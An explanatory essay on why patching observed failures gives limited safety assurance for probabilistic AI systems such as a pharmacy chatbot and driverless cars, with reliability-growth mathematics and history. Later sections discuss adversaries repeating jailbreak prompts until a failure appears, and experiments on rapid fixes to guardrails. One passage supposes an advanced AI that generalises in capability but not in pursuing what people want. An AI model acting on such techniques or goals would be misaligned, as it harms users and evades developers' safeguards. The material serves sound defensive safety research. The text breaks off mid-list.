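# Patching observed failures and other ways to assure the safety of probabilistic AI systems

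## What patching and assurance mean for a probabilistic system

Patching means changing a system after someone observes a failure, to prevent that failure and others like it. Most software developers work this way, and so do AI developers. When a user reports a dangerous answer or a driverless car blocks a fire engine, the company adds a rule, a filter or some training examples. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets a stated safety requirement. A developer can patch a system for years without gaining much assurance about it. The gap between patching and assurance is widest for probabilistic (or stochastic) systems, whose behaviour engineers can describe only with probabilities because the systems sample their outputs at random, their inputs vary unpredictably, or both.

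Suppose a pharmacy's website has an assistant that runs on a language model. The model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and it builds each reply piece by piece, choosing at random among likely continuations. The pharmacy has decided that the assistant must never give doses for children. A parent asks about a painkiller for a two-year-old, and the assistant replies with an adult dose. An engineer adds a rule that blocks any reply in which the word "child" appears near a figure in milligrams, then enters the parent's question again. This time a message appears saying to ask a pharmacist. The manager wants to know whether the assistant is now safe.

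### Failures, edge cases and conditions of use

A failure is one event in which the system does something its safety requirements forbid. Sending the wrong dose to one parent counts as a failure only because the pharmacy had already set a requirement against it. A failure mode is the underlying source of a group of similar failures. In this case, the model might handle ages badly, or it might copy the first dose it finds in the product leaflet, and each problem would need a different repair. Older software papers call a failure mode a "fault" or "bug". In ordinary code, a programmer can usually point to the line at fault, but a trained model seldom has such a line. Its behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical parameters acting together, so whoever sorts the failure reports must rely partly on judgement to decide where one failure mode ends and the next begins.

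*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman's essay on driverless cars, defines an edge case as a situation that the training data under-represents or leaves out, whether or not people find it unusual. Koopman rejects the looser usage, in which people often excuse a failure as an "edge case" too unusual for anyone to have planned for. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. Yellow raincoats are common, but by Koopman's definition they were an edge case for that system.

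The definition also takes in rare combinations of ordinary things. Koopman describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole stands fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any respectable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, and the correct behaviour depends on how the three go together. Twenty such features, each present or absent, already make more than a million combinations, which is why a developer cannot simply collect an example of each. (Whether the rare ones jointly carry a large share of the risk, the "heavy tail" argument, is a question for the mathematical models.)

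Koopman goes further, saying that every mistake by a driverless car, apart from those caused by equipment defects, is by definition an edge case. That seems too strong for AI systems in general. A language model can get a question wrong through chance in sampling, even when its training data covers the question well. A model can also learn the wrong behaviour from many examples that reward it. More data of the same kind would not fix either problem.

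Two further terms define the conditions under which a safety claim holds. The operating domain is the set of conditions, users and tasks for which the developer intends the system. For the pharmacy, this might be adults in one country asking about products it sells. Standards for driverless cars call it the "operational design domain". Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that older safety engineering could often leave the limits of the domain to a human operator, such as a pilot who declines to fly into a storm. A driverless vehicle has to enforce those limits itself, and it needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside its domain.

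The operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. It matters because the overall failure rate is a weighted sum. If inputs of kind *i* make up a share *q*ᵢ of use, and the system fails on them with probability *f*ᵢ, then the overall rate is

*p* = *q*₁*f*₁ + *q*₂*f*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*f*ₙ.

A patch is meant to lower one of the *f* terms. Suppose that questions about children are 1% of the pharmacy's traffic, and that a patch cuts the assistant's failure rate on them from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The overall failure rate falls by 0.01 × (0.01 − 0.0001), or 0.000099. If the same patch makes the assistant fail on an extra 1 in 10,000 of all other questions, the overall rate rises by 0.99 × 0.0001, which is also 0.000099. The two changes cancel out, but an engineer who tests only questions about children will report a hundredfold improvement. The profile can also shift with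 no change to the software. For example, a winter of childhood flu would raise the first *q*.

### Four kinds of patch

The pharmacy's engineer chose a fixed pattern rule, which is ordinary code that compares text or sensor readings with a written pattern. It triggers if and only if the pattern occurs, so a developer can say with certainty what it does to a given reply. But the rule about "child" and milligrams misses replies that say "toddler", give the dose in teaspoons or are written in Spanish. It also blocks a harmless warning to keep 500 mg tablets away from any child.

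The engineer could instead have added an instruction to the model's prompt, the text that the developer places before every user's question. The instruction would tell the model to give no doses for children and to refer the user to a pharmacist. This patch has no trigger, so it is present in every conversation and, together with the rest of the prompt, shifts the probabilities of the model's replies. Because language models handle paraphrase well, one sentence may cover questions that mention toddlers or teaspoons and questions in Spanish. But it may lose its effect in a long conversation, or when a user's wording makes the model more likely to give a dose. It applies only to products that use that prompt, so it wouldn't help a second pharmacy that uses the same model with a different prompt.

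A guardrail is a rule or classifier that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. A classifier guardrail is itself a trained model that scores each text and blocks those above a threshold. To patch it, the developer adds the failed replies to its training data, usually with variations and some similar but harmless texts, and retrains it. The retrained guardrail will block many texts that resemble the examples and some that don't. The developer has to measure what it blocks, because the code doesn't show this. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous doses but also more legitimate questions. Patching the guardrail doesn't change the model behind it, which still produces adult doses for children, so any that the classifier misses reach the parent.

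Further training of the model has the broadest effect. The developer trains it on examples of the failure paired with the reply it should have given, which changes parameters used in every later reply. Again there is no trigger, and the change is present wherever the model is used. The new behaviour may extend to dosing questions that were not in the training examples. It may also extend too far, to adults asking about their own medicine, or disrupt unrelated behaviour. Koopman notes that retraining may even fail to fix the edge case that prompted it. He speculates that the cause is "end-to-end" learning, in which a car's path from sensors to driving commands is learned as a whole rather than engineered in parts, but says the question remains open.

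### What randomness changes

When ordinary code crashes on an empty list, a programmer can fix it by adding the right check. The program does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so one rerun confirms the repair. If the repair is wrong or breaks something else, that will also happen the same way each time. A language model can answer the same question correctly ninety-nine times and dangerously the hundredth. Patching a model usually lowers the probability of a failure without bringing it to zero, except where the patch is a fixed rule that matches the input.

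Take a failure that occurs in 1 of 100 tries, and a patch that cuts this to 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent tries the expected number of failures drops from 100 to 1. The chance of at least one failure is one minus the chance that every try goes well:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 0.63.

After a hundredfold improvement, the failure still has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 10,000 tries. To get that chance below 5%, the developer would need to reduce the failure rate to about 1 in 195,000. A popular service would handle many more than 10,000 tries. At a million a day, the patched system would still fail about 100 times daily.

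The same arithmetic applies when an engineer retests the system after a patch. At the original failure rate of 1 in 100, ten reruns in a row come out clean about 90% of the time even without a patch, so a handful of good replies after a new instruction or a round of training is almost no evidence that the change worked. Someone who wants the failure can also keep repeating the request. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a script that sends it about 6,900 times has an even chance of producing the failure at least once.

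Developers can turn off sampling so that the model always picks the most probable continuation. The engineer's rerun then gives the same result every time for that exact wording. But parents will still word the question in different ways, so the inputs remain random. Driverless cars have the same problem even when their software is fully deterministic, because no two approaches to a junction produce the same camera images.

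A hundredfold reduction is still useful, since it prevents ninety-nine of every hundred such failures. That may well be enough if each failure only annoys a user for a minute. But when a failure can poison a child, what matters is how often failures still happen.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The manager's question has no single answer because people use "safe" for at least three different claims.

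The strongest claim is that a stated failure cannot happen. Supporting it requires a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do, and a proof or physical barrier that covers every case within that specification. The claim can be true of a named failure under named assumptions, but no one can establish it for a whole system. The US Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) states that absolute safety is impossible because no system is free of every hazardous condition, and it treats safety as a level of risk that some authority has accepted.

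A second claim is that the failure's rate lies below a stated bound with stated confidence, for example fewer than one dangerous dose per million questions, with 95% confidence, under a given operational profile. Car safety standards also use the idea of tolerable risk, but often without a number. Koopman and Widen explain that ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on "societal moral concepts", so engineers can't compute the bound from test data alone. Koopman and Widen also observe that carmakers tend to treat each identified hazard separately, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to quantify the net risk of the whole vehicle. Under UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, the developer must defend the overall risk in a safety case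 (a structured argument with its evidence). Overall risk matters for patching because a thousand patched failure modes, each still occurring once in a million uses, can together produce a failure about once in a thousand uses.

People in the driverless-car industry more often mean the third thing, that the system does better than a reference such as human drivers. This is called "positive risk balance". Koopman and Widen identify it as the main criterion in the public safety messages of the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise, but they think it is inadequate alone. It is hard to construct a fair baseline for comparing human and automated driving. A good average can also hide risk transferred from some people to others. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district with some of the busiest emergency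 services in the country. No one showed definitively that robotaxi interference with emergency crews had injured anyone, but a simple crash count leaves out the risk from delayed fire engines. The US road safety regulator traditionally looks for a specific defect behind a pattern of losses rather than weighing the net balance, so a fleet could outperform human drivers and still face a recall.

The pharmacy's assistant can still recommend an adult dose for a child, so it is not safe in the strongest sense. It may already do better than a parent using a search engine, but nobody has checked. Its failure rate is unknown, and one successful rerun provides almost no evidence about it.

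### "Fly-fix-fly" and "penetrate and patch"

Engineers argued over this practice long before language models existed. In aviation it was called "fly-fix-fly". As *History of System Safety* (2018) describes it, engineers designed an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, flew it until it crashed, fixed it and flew it again. According to a textbook chapter, *The History of System Safety*, this worked best with low, slow aircraft and was unacceptable for nuclear weapons and space travel, where the first accident could be intolerable. The National Academies' *The Silent Safety Program Revisited* attributes the move away from fly-fix-fly to the destructive potential, cost and complexity of 1950s aircraft and missiles.

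The Air Force Safety Agency says that waiting for accidents to reveal design problems is not feasible economically, politically or ethically. By its figures, the Air Force's rate of serious aircraft accidents fell from over 10 per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s to under 2 in the late 1980s, but annual losses rose from about $100 million to nearly $1 billion because each aircraft had become so expensive. Fixes made after the fact also cost money. By a conservative estimate, 66 safety changes to the F-14 fighter cost at least $110 million between 1973 and 1982.

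The replacement was "identify-analyze-control", in which engineers look for hazards in the design before anyone flies it. A patch made after an accident comes too late to protect the people in that accident. The handbook compares the F-14, which had a formal programme of this kind, with the older F-4, which did not. Accidents from material failure ran at 5.77 per 100,000 hours for the F-14 airframe and 9.52 for the F-4, though the handbook says differences in technology, contractors and operating conditions probably explain part of the gap. It also counts "unidentified risk" as part of the total risk, and calls it real and important but not measurable. Looking for hazards in advance reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

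In computer security, "penetrate and patch" meant that experts tried to break into a system, the manufacturer closed the holes they found, and the buyer took the result as secure. Roger Schell, an Air Force officer who had served on such "tiger teams", called the practice a treadmill in *Computer Security* (1979). His teams had found serious weaknesses within hours or days in every system they tried. One was Multics, which had the best security design they had met. It checked whether a user had permission for a request before carrying it out, but the user could alter the request between the two steps. The manufacturer, Honeywell, produced a new version that corrected every implementation flaw the team had reported, and the team broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

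Schell gave several reasons for this record. New attackers tend to find holes that earlier teams missed. Holes come from human oversight on a hard design problem, and the people who write the fixes face the same problem, so their fixes are likely to be flawed too. An attacker needs only one hole, so the defender must find them all. Testing a computer against every possible program would take longer than the sun will last, so a tiger team that finds no holes has shown only that its own attempts failed. He wanted designers to put all access control into a small "security kernel" and to make the strongest kind of claim about it, a mathematical proof that it permits no violation.

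His objection assumes an opponent who searches for holes. It doesn't depend on randomness, since Multics was ordinary code and each fix could in principle close its hole for good. In aviation, the objection was to the harm done by each accident. Where accidents are survivable or do little damage, and designs change slowly, learning from them has a good record. Koopman allows that fixing problems as they appeared may have been enough in the early stages of driverless cars, as it was in early aviation, but he argues that aviation would never have become as safe as it is now by waiting for crashes. How far a developer can get by finding and fixing failures depends on how many failure modes remain and how often each one occurs.

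## Mathematical models of finding and fixing failures

Since the 1970s, software engineers have used equations to predict how a program's failure rate falls as people use it and its makers repair it. Most of these "reliability growth" models extrapolate from the failures seen so far, which works over the short term but not over periods of use far longer than the one observed. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) instead gives a way to calculate the highest failure rate that could be left after a given amount of use, based on an estimate of how many failure modes the system had.

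### The highest failure rate that can remain

Take one failure mode that occurs at random, on average *r* times per unit of use. The unit can be an hour, a mile or a conversation. After *t* units, the probability that the mode has never occurred is exp(−*rt*), where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x* and *e* is about 2.718. Suppose the developer removes a mode completely the first time it causes a failure. The mode is then still in the system at time *t* only if it has never occurred, so on average it adds this much to the failure rate:

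*r* exp(−*rt*).

If the mode's rate is high, the developer has almost certainly found it already. If its rate is very low, it has probably survived but adds little. The worst mode lies somewhere in between. Differentiating the expression with respect to *r* gives (1 − *rt*) exp(−*rt*), which is zero when *r* = 1/*t*. At that rate the mode adds exp(−1)/*t*, or 1/(*et*), and no other rate can add more. If the system started with *N* modes, then

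failure rate after *t* units of use ≤ *N*/(*et*).

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has now held a million conversations. The table shows what failure modes of different rates still add.

| Original rate of the mode | Chance that it has not yet occurred | Failures it still adds per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
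| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 0.37 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 0.09 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 0.01 |

If the assistant started with 50 failure modes, its failure rate after those million conversations is at most 50/(*e* × 1,000,000), or about 1 in 54,000, and after ten million it is at most about 1 in 540,000.

The bound applies to the average, so an unlucky system can do worse. Most systems should do better, because the failure rate reaches the bound only if all *N* modes have the rate 1/*t*. Suppose instead that the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, with as many modes between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and so on. The bound is then about 4.2 times too high. Bishop and Bloomfield expect it to be less than ten times too high for most realistic software.

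### Imperfect fixes, changing inputs and slow diagnosis

The derivation assumes that each fix removes its own failure mode without changing the rates of the others. It also assumes that the inputs are stable, so each mode keeps the same rate, and that the developer notices every failure and corrects it immediately. None of these assumptions is quite true of a language model or a driverless car, but Bishop and Bloomfield also worked out what happens when they don't hold.

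A bad fix may replace the old failure mode with a new one. If this happens at time *c*, the new mode has been exposed to only *t* − *c* units of use, so it adds at most 1/(*e*(*t* − *c*)). This bound is uselessly large just after the fix, but much later it is close to the original 1/(*et*). The same formula covers a patch that lowers a mode's rate without removing it, as most patches to a language model do, because the remaining mode behaves like a new one introduced at the time of the patch. But this is reassuring only if each bad fix creates at most one new mode. If fixes create modes faster than they remove them, *N* grows and so does the bound.

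Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, were less willing to average over bad fixes. They said there is no upper limit to the harm that one bad fix can do to the reliability of a safety-critical system. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the system for a long time and see no failure arise from the fix. They also complained that nobody had seriously tried to model the fixing itself. More than thirty years later, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), including Strigini, still list "debug effectiveness" as an open question in scenario-based testing, where developers test driverless cars on selected high-risk situations.

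If diagnosis is slow, so that a mode has to cause *d* failures on average before the developer corrects it, the bound becomes *Nd*/(*et*). For example, if parents report only one wrong dose in twenty, *d* is 20 and the pharmacy needs twenty times as many conversations to reach the same bound. If every fix takes another *L* units of use to reach all users, the most recent *L* units don't count, and the bound is *N*/(*e*(*t* − *L*)). A lag of a week matters little for a service with years of use, provided that the inputs remain random.

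The failure rate jumps when the inputs change. Suppose the assistant's use falls into *P* separate kinds, such as winter questions about flu and spring questions about hay fever, and each kind has its own *N*/*P* modes. When the first winter comes, the assistant has not yet answered any flu questions, so its earlier record provides no bound for them. But once each kind has had *t*/*P* of use, the bound within each is (*N*/*P*)/(*e* × *t*/*P*), which is *N*/(*et*) again. Bishop and Bloomfield therefore expect the bound to hold in the long run for inputs that vary in cycles, but it would not hold if new kinds of input kept appearing.

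The number of modes matters even when every assumption is true. Let the total failure rate at the start be *R*, divided equally among *N* modes, so that each has rate *R*/*N*. After *t* units of use the failure rate is

*R* exp(−*Rt*/*N*).

If *N* increases while *R* stays the same, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the failure rate stays at *R*. In the limit, the system has infinitely many infinitely small modes, and the developer can fix failures forever without changing the failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield mention this as an extreme case, but a system with a finite number of modes can be close enough to it for practical purposes.

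The bound has held fairly well for ordinary software. In one experiment, with three versions of a program that contained 31 distinct faults, most of the measured times to failure were better than the bound. The only one that was far worse resulted from a bad fix, which had little effect later. Telephone switches in the field sometimes beat the bound by more than a factor of ten, but became less reliable when the maker installed them at new sites with different patterns of use. However, the researchers already knew how many faults had turned up, and for the field data they assumed the total was 50% higher. A developer who wants a prediction needs to know *N*, the number of faults, in advance. Engineers estimate it for conventional programs from the number of lines of code, but nobody has a comparable rule for estimating a trained model's number of failure modes from its number of parameters.

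### The *k*/*t* law and Adams's data from IBM

In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball independently reached a similar result in 1995 and 1996, using mathematics from thermodynamics. They wanted to explain why engineers had observed the failure rate of a large system falling roughly as *k*/*t* for some constant *k*, much more slowly than the chance that any one bug survives testing, which falls exponentially.

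Under the same assumptions, the failure rate at time *t* can't exceed the number of failure modes the system started with, divided by *t*. The rate never rises during testing, so the present rate can't exceed the average since testing began, which is the number of failures so far divided by *t*. Each failure led to the removal of one mode, so there can't have been more failures than the system had modes at the start.

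Why the rate doesn't fall much faster is a less tidy matter. A system with a single mode does improve exponentially. But if a large system has modes at every rate over a wide range, there are always some that occur about once in the period of testing so far, and these keep the rate up. Brady and colleagues argue that the number of modes with rates near *r* should be proportional to 1/*r*. This means about 2.3*k* modes for every tenfold step down in rate. Adding up what they contribute after *t* tests gives

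∫ *r* × (*k*/*r*) × exp(−*rt*) d*r* = *k*/*t*.

With *k* = 10, the failure rate is about 1 in 100,000 after a million tests and 1 in a million after ten million. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as much testing and reveals another 23 failure modes. The average time to the next failure is *t*/*k*, so if *k* is 1 or more, it is never longer than the testing already done.

Real systems can do worse than this for a while. Littlewood and Strigini report data from testing a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units, so the ratio of running time to estimate was 22. After the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate was 1,054, a ratio of about 70. Running time had grown almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure had grown less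 than fourfold. Under the *k*/*t* law the ratio would have stayed constant. Under Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions it can never exceed *N*/*e*, so a ratio of 70 would mean that the system had at least 190 faults to begin with, about 60 of them still undiscovered.

The best-known data on the rates of individual faults come from *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), by Edward Adams of IBM. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), Adams analysed design errors that customers had reported in IBM software from 1975 to 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years (60,000 months) of operation. Customers could run into such rare faults because many machines ran the software at once. Ten thousand machines, for example, accumulate 5,000 years of operation in six months.

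At the other end of the scale, *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) reports from the same study that about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures. Brady and colleagues find that Adams's figures fit their 1/*r* distribution at the lower rates and a steeper one at the higher rates. The fit depends on their claim that his tables show the density of faults multiplied by the rate, and that he misread them as showing the density alone.

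Ladkin draws too strong a conclusion from the same figures. He says that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures, and asks what to do about the remaining third. But the third in those figures is a share of the faults, not of the failures. Faults that each occur once in 5,000 years cause very few failures unless there are a great many of them. A thousand such faults would together make a machine fail about once in five years.

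According to Adams, most of the benefit of fixing defects came from a fairly small number that caused frequent failures and that customers met early in the software's life. Adams advised that once the code had seen some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer would do better to wait for a problem and then install the fix than to install every fix in advance. Fixes introduce errors of their own (Hatton cites a figure of one faulty correction in seven), so it makes little sense to accept that risk to remove a fault that will probably not occur for thousands of years.

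### Koopman's two cases

The rates in Adams's data varied enormously. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) makes the point about numbers more starkly with two imaginary driverless cars, each with failure modes that all occur at the same rate. Both cars meet an unsafe "surprise" once in a million miles, and both get a billion miles of testing, which Koopman calculates is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. His target is one critical mishap in 100 million miles.

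Suppose two cars each drive a billion test miles, and the developer perfectly fixes every surprise that appears. The first car has 100 possible surprises, each of which occurs on average once in 100 million miles, so each should appear about ten times. The chance that a given surprise never appears is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the developer almost certainly removes them all. The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each of which occurs on average once in 100 billion miles. The chance that a given surprise never appears is exp(−0.01), or about 99%, so the developer sees and fixes about 1% of them. This raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

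Real systems probably fall between these extremes. A third car follows the 1/*r* distribution, with about 115 failure modes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from once in 10 million miles to once in a trillion. It too starts with a surprise every million miles. The table compares all three after a billion miles.

| Modes at the start | Modes found | Average distance between surprises | Worst case by *N*/(*et*) |
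|---|---|---|---|
| 100, all equally rare | practically all | 22 billion miles | 27 million miles |
| 115, of very different rates | about 52 | 100 million miles | 24 million miles |
| 100,000, all equally rare | about 995 | 1.01 million miles | 27,000 miles |

The car with 115 failure modes becomes a hundred times safer and reaches the target, although more than half of its modes are still undiscovered. For the car with 100,000 modes, the bound is useless because the car's failure rate was already 37 times lower than the bound before any fixes. Bishop and Bloomfield have a tighter version that also uses the starting failure rate. Even after 100 billion miles of testing, the car with 100,000 modes would have an unexpected failure every 2.7 million miles.

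A developer could tell the extremes apart from the record. The car with 100 modes would have half its failures in the first 70 million miles and then go quiet. The car with 100,000 would go on failing about once in a million miles, almost always in a new way. (How to estimate the number of modes still unseen is a question for the statistics of testing.)

Koopman does not claim to know which car is realistic. His slide on the real world is titled "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he says only that a heavy tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety with a simple "drive/fail/fix" process. He wants developers to generalise from the surprises they have seen to whole classes of surprises, and he wants cars to detect a surprise and stay safe while it lasts.

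### The argument that patching cannot be enough

Others have turned the example into a general argument against patching. The argument assumes that rare failure modes together account for much of the risk, that they are distinct from one another, that fixing one does little about the rest, and that they are severe. If all four assumptions are true, a developer may fix failures for years and leave most of the risk in place.

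AI safety researchers have debated one version that uses combinatorics to support the premise about rare modes. Suppose a driverless car has 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new problem. That makes 100⁶, or a trillion, places where something can go wrong. Counting each set of six only once gives about 1.2 billion, still far too many to work through. If 30% of the car's problems are of this kind, its engineers could spend millions of hours on fixes and barely change the failure rate.

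A critic of this version replied that possible failures can be numerous without being likely. That is right, because in the equations above even a trillion failure modes matter only if their combined rate is significant. Adams's data fit both sides, since a third of the faults were extremely rare but 2% of the faults caused most of the failures. Rare faults are a minor worry for a new product full of common ones. They become the main worry after the developer has fixed the common faults, if the failure rate is still too high.

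In Bishop and Bloomfield's model, a mode is whatever one fix removes, so two failures are distinct modes only if no single fix removes both. Suppose that each fix to Koopman's car with 100,000 surprises removed a thousand similar surprises. The surprises would then form 100 groups, each appearing once in 100 million miles, and the car would improve as fast as the one with 100 modes. A developer who repairs only the recognition of one yellow raincoat may therefore have 99,999 surprises left, but repairing the recognition of people in unusual clothing may leave far fewer. Only experiments on real fixes can show how many similar failures a fix removes.

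The same point was central to the debate about advanced AI. One participant argued that a system able to cause a catastrophe on purpose would have to generalise very well to new situations, and should therefore also cope with rare ones, or learn to as it met them. The other replied that a system might generalise well in its power to affect the world but badly in its pursuit of what people want. Both thought this possible, so the exchange neither rules out the risk nor shows that it is large.

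The same version illustrates the premise about severity with a fire insurer. The insurer's claims follow a power law with a very heavy tail, where the probability density of a claim of size *x* falls as 1/*x*ᵃ, with 1 < *a* ≤ 2. The average claim is infinite, even though every claim is finite. After each big fire, the insurer finds a way to prevent fires of that sort. The once-a-year fires almost disappear within a few years, and the once-a-decade fires within a few decades. The insurer has then prevented 95% of fires, but its expected profit is still minus infinity, because the infinite expected loss comes from ruinous fires that have not happened yet.

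Several readers objected that insurance policies have limits, so the company's expected loss is finite and it may well be profitable. The story's author largely accepted this. He said that, apart from risks to human survival, long-tail problems usually come from large numbers of unrelated rare events, each with serious but limited consequences. That description fits Koopman's 100,000 surprises better than the infinite average.

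Patching can still be inadequate when there are few failure modes, because even the first failure may be intolerable. This was the objection to using fly-fix-fly for nuclear weapons. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent wrong orders to the market for about 45 minutes, which ruined the company. Brady and colleagues suggest accounting for severity by applying their law only to severe bugs, such as those that could kill people. This gives a separate *k* for deadly failures, but each of those modes may still kill someone before the developer learns of it.

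The most practical objection to the argument is that large technology companies build enormously complex software by releasing it with bugs and fixing them as they come up. Defenders of the argument agree, but reply that the software is still full of bugs and that the companies would have gone out of business long ago if one in a hundred of those bugs killed somebody. The objector answered that every use requires some level of reliability, which patching and testing reach in some fields but not in others. This seems the most sensible reading, because the four premises do not show that patching fails everywhere. A developer needs to ask how low the failure rate must go and how much use it would take to get there.

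### A small catalogue of failures in a bounded domain

In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) accept the argument for language models in open-ended use but reject it for most actual products. They show that if a domain keeps producing failures that no existing fix covers, then no finite list of fixes can cover every failure mode. This is true almost by definition, and they point out that it concerns the worst case. Infinitely many modes could be left uncovered and still cause hardly any failures.

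A company normally uses a model within a narrow domain, such as reviewing contracts or answering customers. Arbuzov and colleagues call such a domain a "patch", as in a patch of ground rather than a repair. They define it by its inputs, data formats, users, knowledge sources, acceptance standards, rules, task length and time period. If one of these changes enough to make different failures possible, they treat the result as a new domain. They argue that failures within a fixed domain fall into a few recurring types.

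Their main evidence is a set of published classifications of errors. One of these, ErrorAtlas, sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, and a few categories account for most of the failures. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, two types of error make up 86% of failures. One fix can also address several categories. For example, a Python interpreter helps with arithmetic, units, counting and dates.

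From this they propose a law of discovery. After *T* observed failures, the number of distinct types discovered is at most

*A* + *σ* ln *T*,

up to the total size of the catalogue, where *A* and *σ* are constants for the domain. With their cautious value of 1.85 for *σ*, and if discovery keeps pace with this limit, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many.

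This law and Koopman's example give very different forecasts. With *A* set to zero, as in Arbuzov and colleagues' calibration, a thousand failures would reveal at most 13 types, compared with about 995 in Koopman's car with 100,000 surprises. If the logarithmic curve is accurate, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about *σ*/*T*, or 0.2% after a thousand failures, compared with 99% in Koopman's car.

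The *k*/*t* law also implies a logarithmic curve, because under it the number of modes found grows as *k* times the logarithm of use. *σ* therefore corresponds to *k*. Arbuzov and colleagues' position is much more hopeful than Koopman's worst case, but even if they are right, a tenfold improvement still takes ten times as much use until the developer has found every mode in the catalogue.

Their formula for the number of fixes a developer needs has a similar catch. To bring the error rate on difficult decisions down from *h* to *ε*, with a catalogue of *C* types, it is enough to fix the *m* most common types, where

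*m* ≥ *C* raised to the power (1 − *ε*/*h*).

For the 17 categories in ErrorAtlas, halving the error rate takes 5 fixes, cutting it tenfold takes 13, and cutting it a hundredfold takes all 17. The formula also treats each fix as perfect. Arbuzov and colleagues warn that it applies to single decisions, and that an answer that depends on many decisions needs nearly complete coverage. So a small library of fixes may make a product much more useful, but it won't achieve the very low failure rates that safety often requires.

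The evidence for the law is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues call it an empirical postulate and do not claim to have derived it. They have only the final number of categories in each classification, and nobody has published how that number grew as failures accumulated. They add that the number of types might grow as a power of *T*, which would be faster.

A more serious problem is that people choose the categories, and a category may contain many failure modes. One of the two dominant types on HumanEval is "AssertionError", which there normally means the program's output did not match the expected answer. It therefore covers almost every way of getting an exercise wrong, and no single fix could remove it. Arbuzov and colleagues recognise the gap between categories and underlying failure modes and say no one has measured it. Without that measurement, the 17 categories could contain 17 failure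 modes or 100,000.

### Inputs from an adversary

The models all assume that each failure mode keeps a stable rate, which requires the mix of inputs to stay the same. This assumption is doubtful for driverless cars, even when nobody is trying to make them fail. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update, which could come weekly, and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience.

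The assumption fails altogether when there is an adversary. Ordinary parents might ask a question that leads the pharmacy's assistant to give a dangerous dose only once in 100 million conversations. After a million conversations, there is a 99% chance that the question has never come up. But an adversary who knows the question can ask it as often as they like, so the pharmacy can't use its rate *r* among parents to predict how often it will now occur.

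Against such an opponent, the number of surviving failure modes matters more than the failure rate. After a billion miles, the car with 115 modes had become a hundred times safer in ordinary traffic, but about 63 modes remained for an attacker to look for. Brady and colleagues show that debugging with random tests removes only the minimum number of bugs needed to pass the tests. They call this a version of Murphy's law, and note that a change in how people use the system may later trigger the remaining bugs.

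Fixing each failure immediately doesn't restore the *k*/*t* law. Suppose attackers send one in every thousand inputs and need a thousand attempts, on average, to find a new failure mode, so they cause one failure per million inputs. Each time the developer removes a mode, the attackers start looking for another, and the failure rate stays at one in a million until the remaining modes run out or become harder to find. With 99,000 modes left, this could go on for 99 billion inputs.

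Patch lag also does far more harm when someone is attacking the system. In ordinary use, a failure mode that has just appeared for the first time in years will probably not recur in the week before the fix arrives. An attacker who has found it can use it throughout that week and tell others about it. Once the fix arrives, the attacker's obvious next step is to try a slightly different wording, as Schell's tiger teams tried new ways into a computer after its manufacturer had closed holes in it. The number of attempts needed depends on how much the fix covers besides the input that prompted it.

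## Experiments on how far and how fast fixes work

To measure how far a fix reaches beyond the input that prompted it, researchers apply it and then test the system on the same failure, similar failures and harmless requests. Most of these experiments use jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer requests that its developer wants it to refuse. Most of the fixes change a guardrail rather than the model itself.

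### Five fixes from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer can respond after seeing a new attack only a few times. They took six known jailbreak strategies and three language models, each with a guardrail screening its inputs. For each strategy they gave the defender a few successful attacks, sometimes only one. A language model then wrote up to a thousand imitations of each attack, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers used these to build five kinds of fix:

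- pattern rules, which a language model wrote and revised until they matched the attacks but not a set of harmless prompts
- a retrained guardrail
- a simple classifier trained on numerical summaries of the prompts
- the old guardrail, with the five most similar past attacks added to its own prompt
- a reminder, attached to each user's prompt, to consider the request carefully

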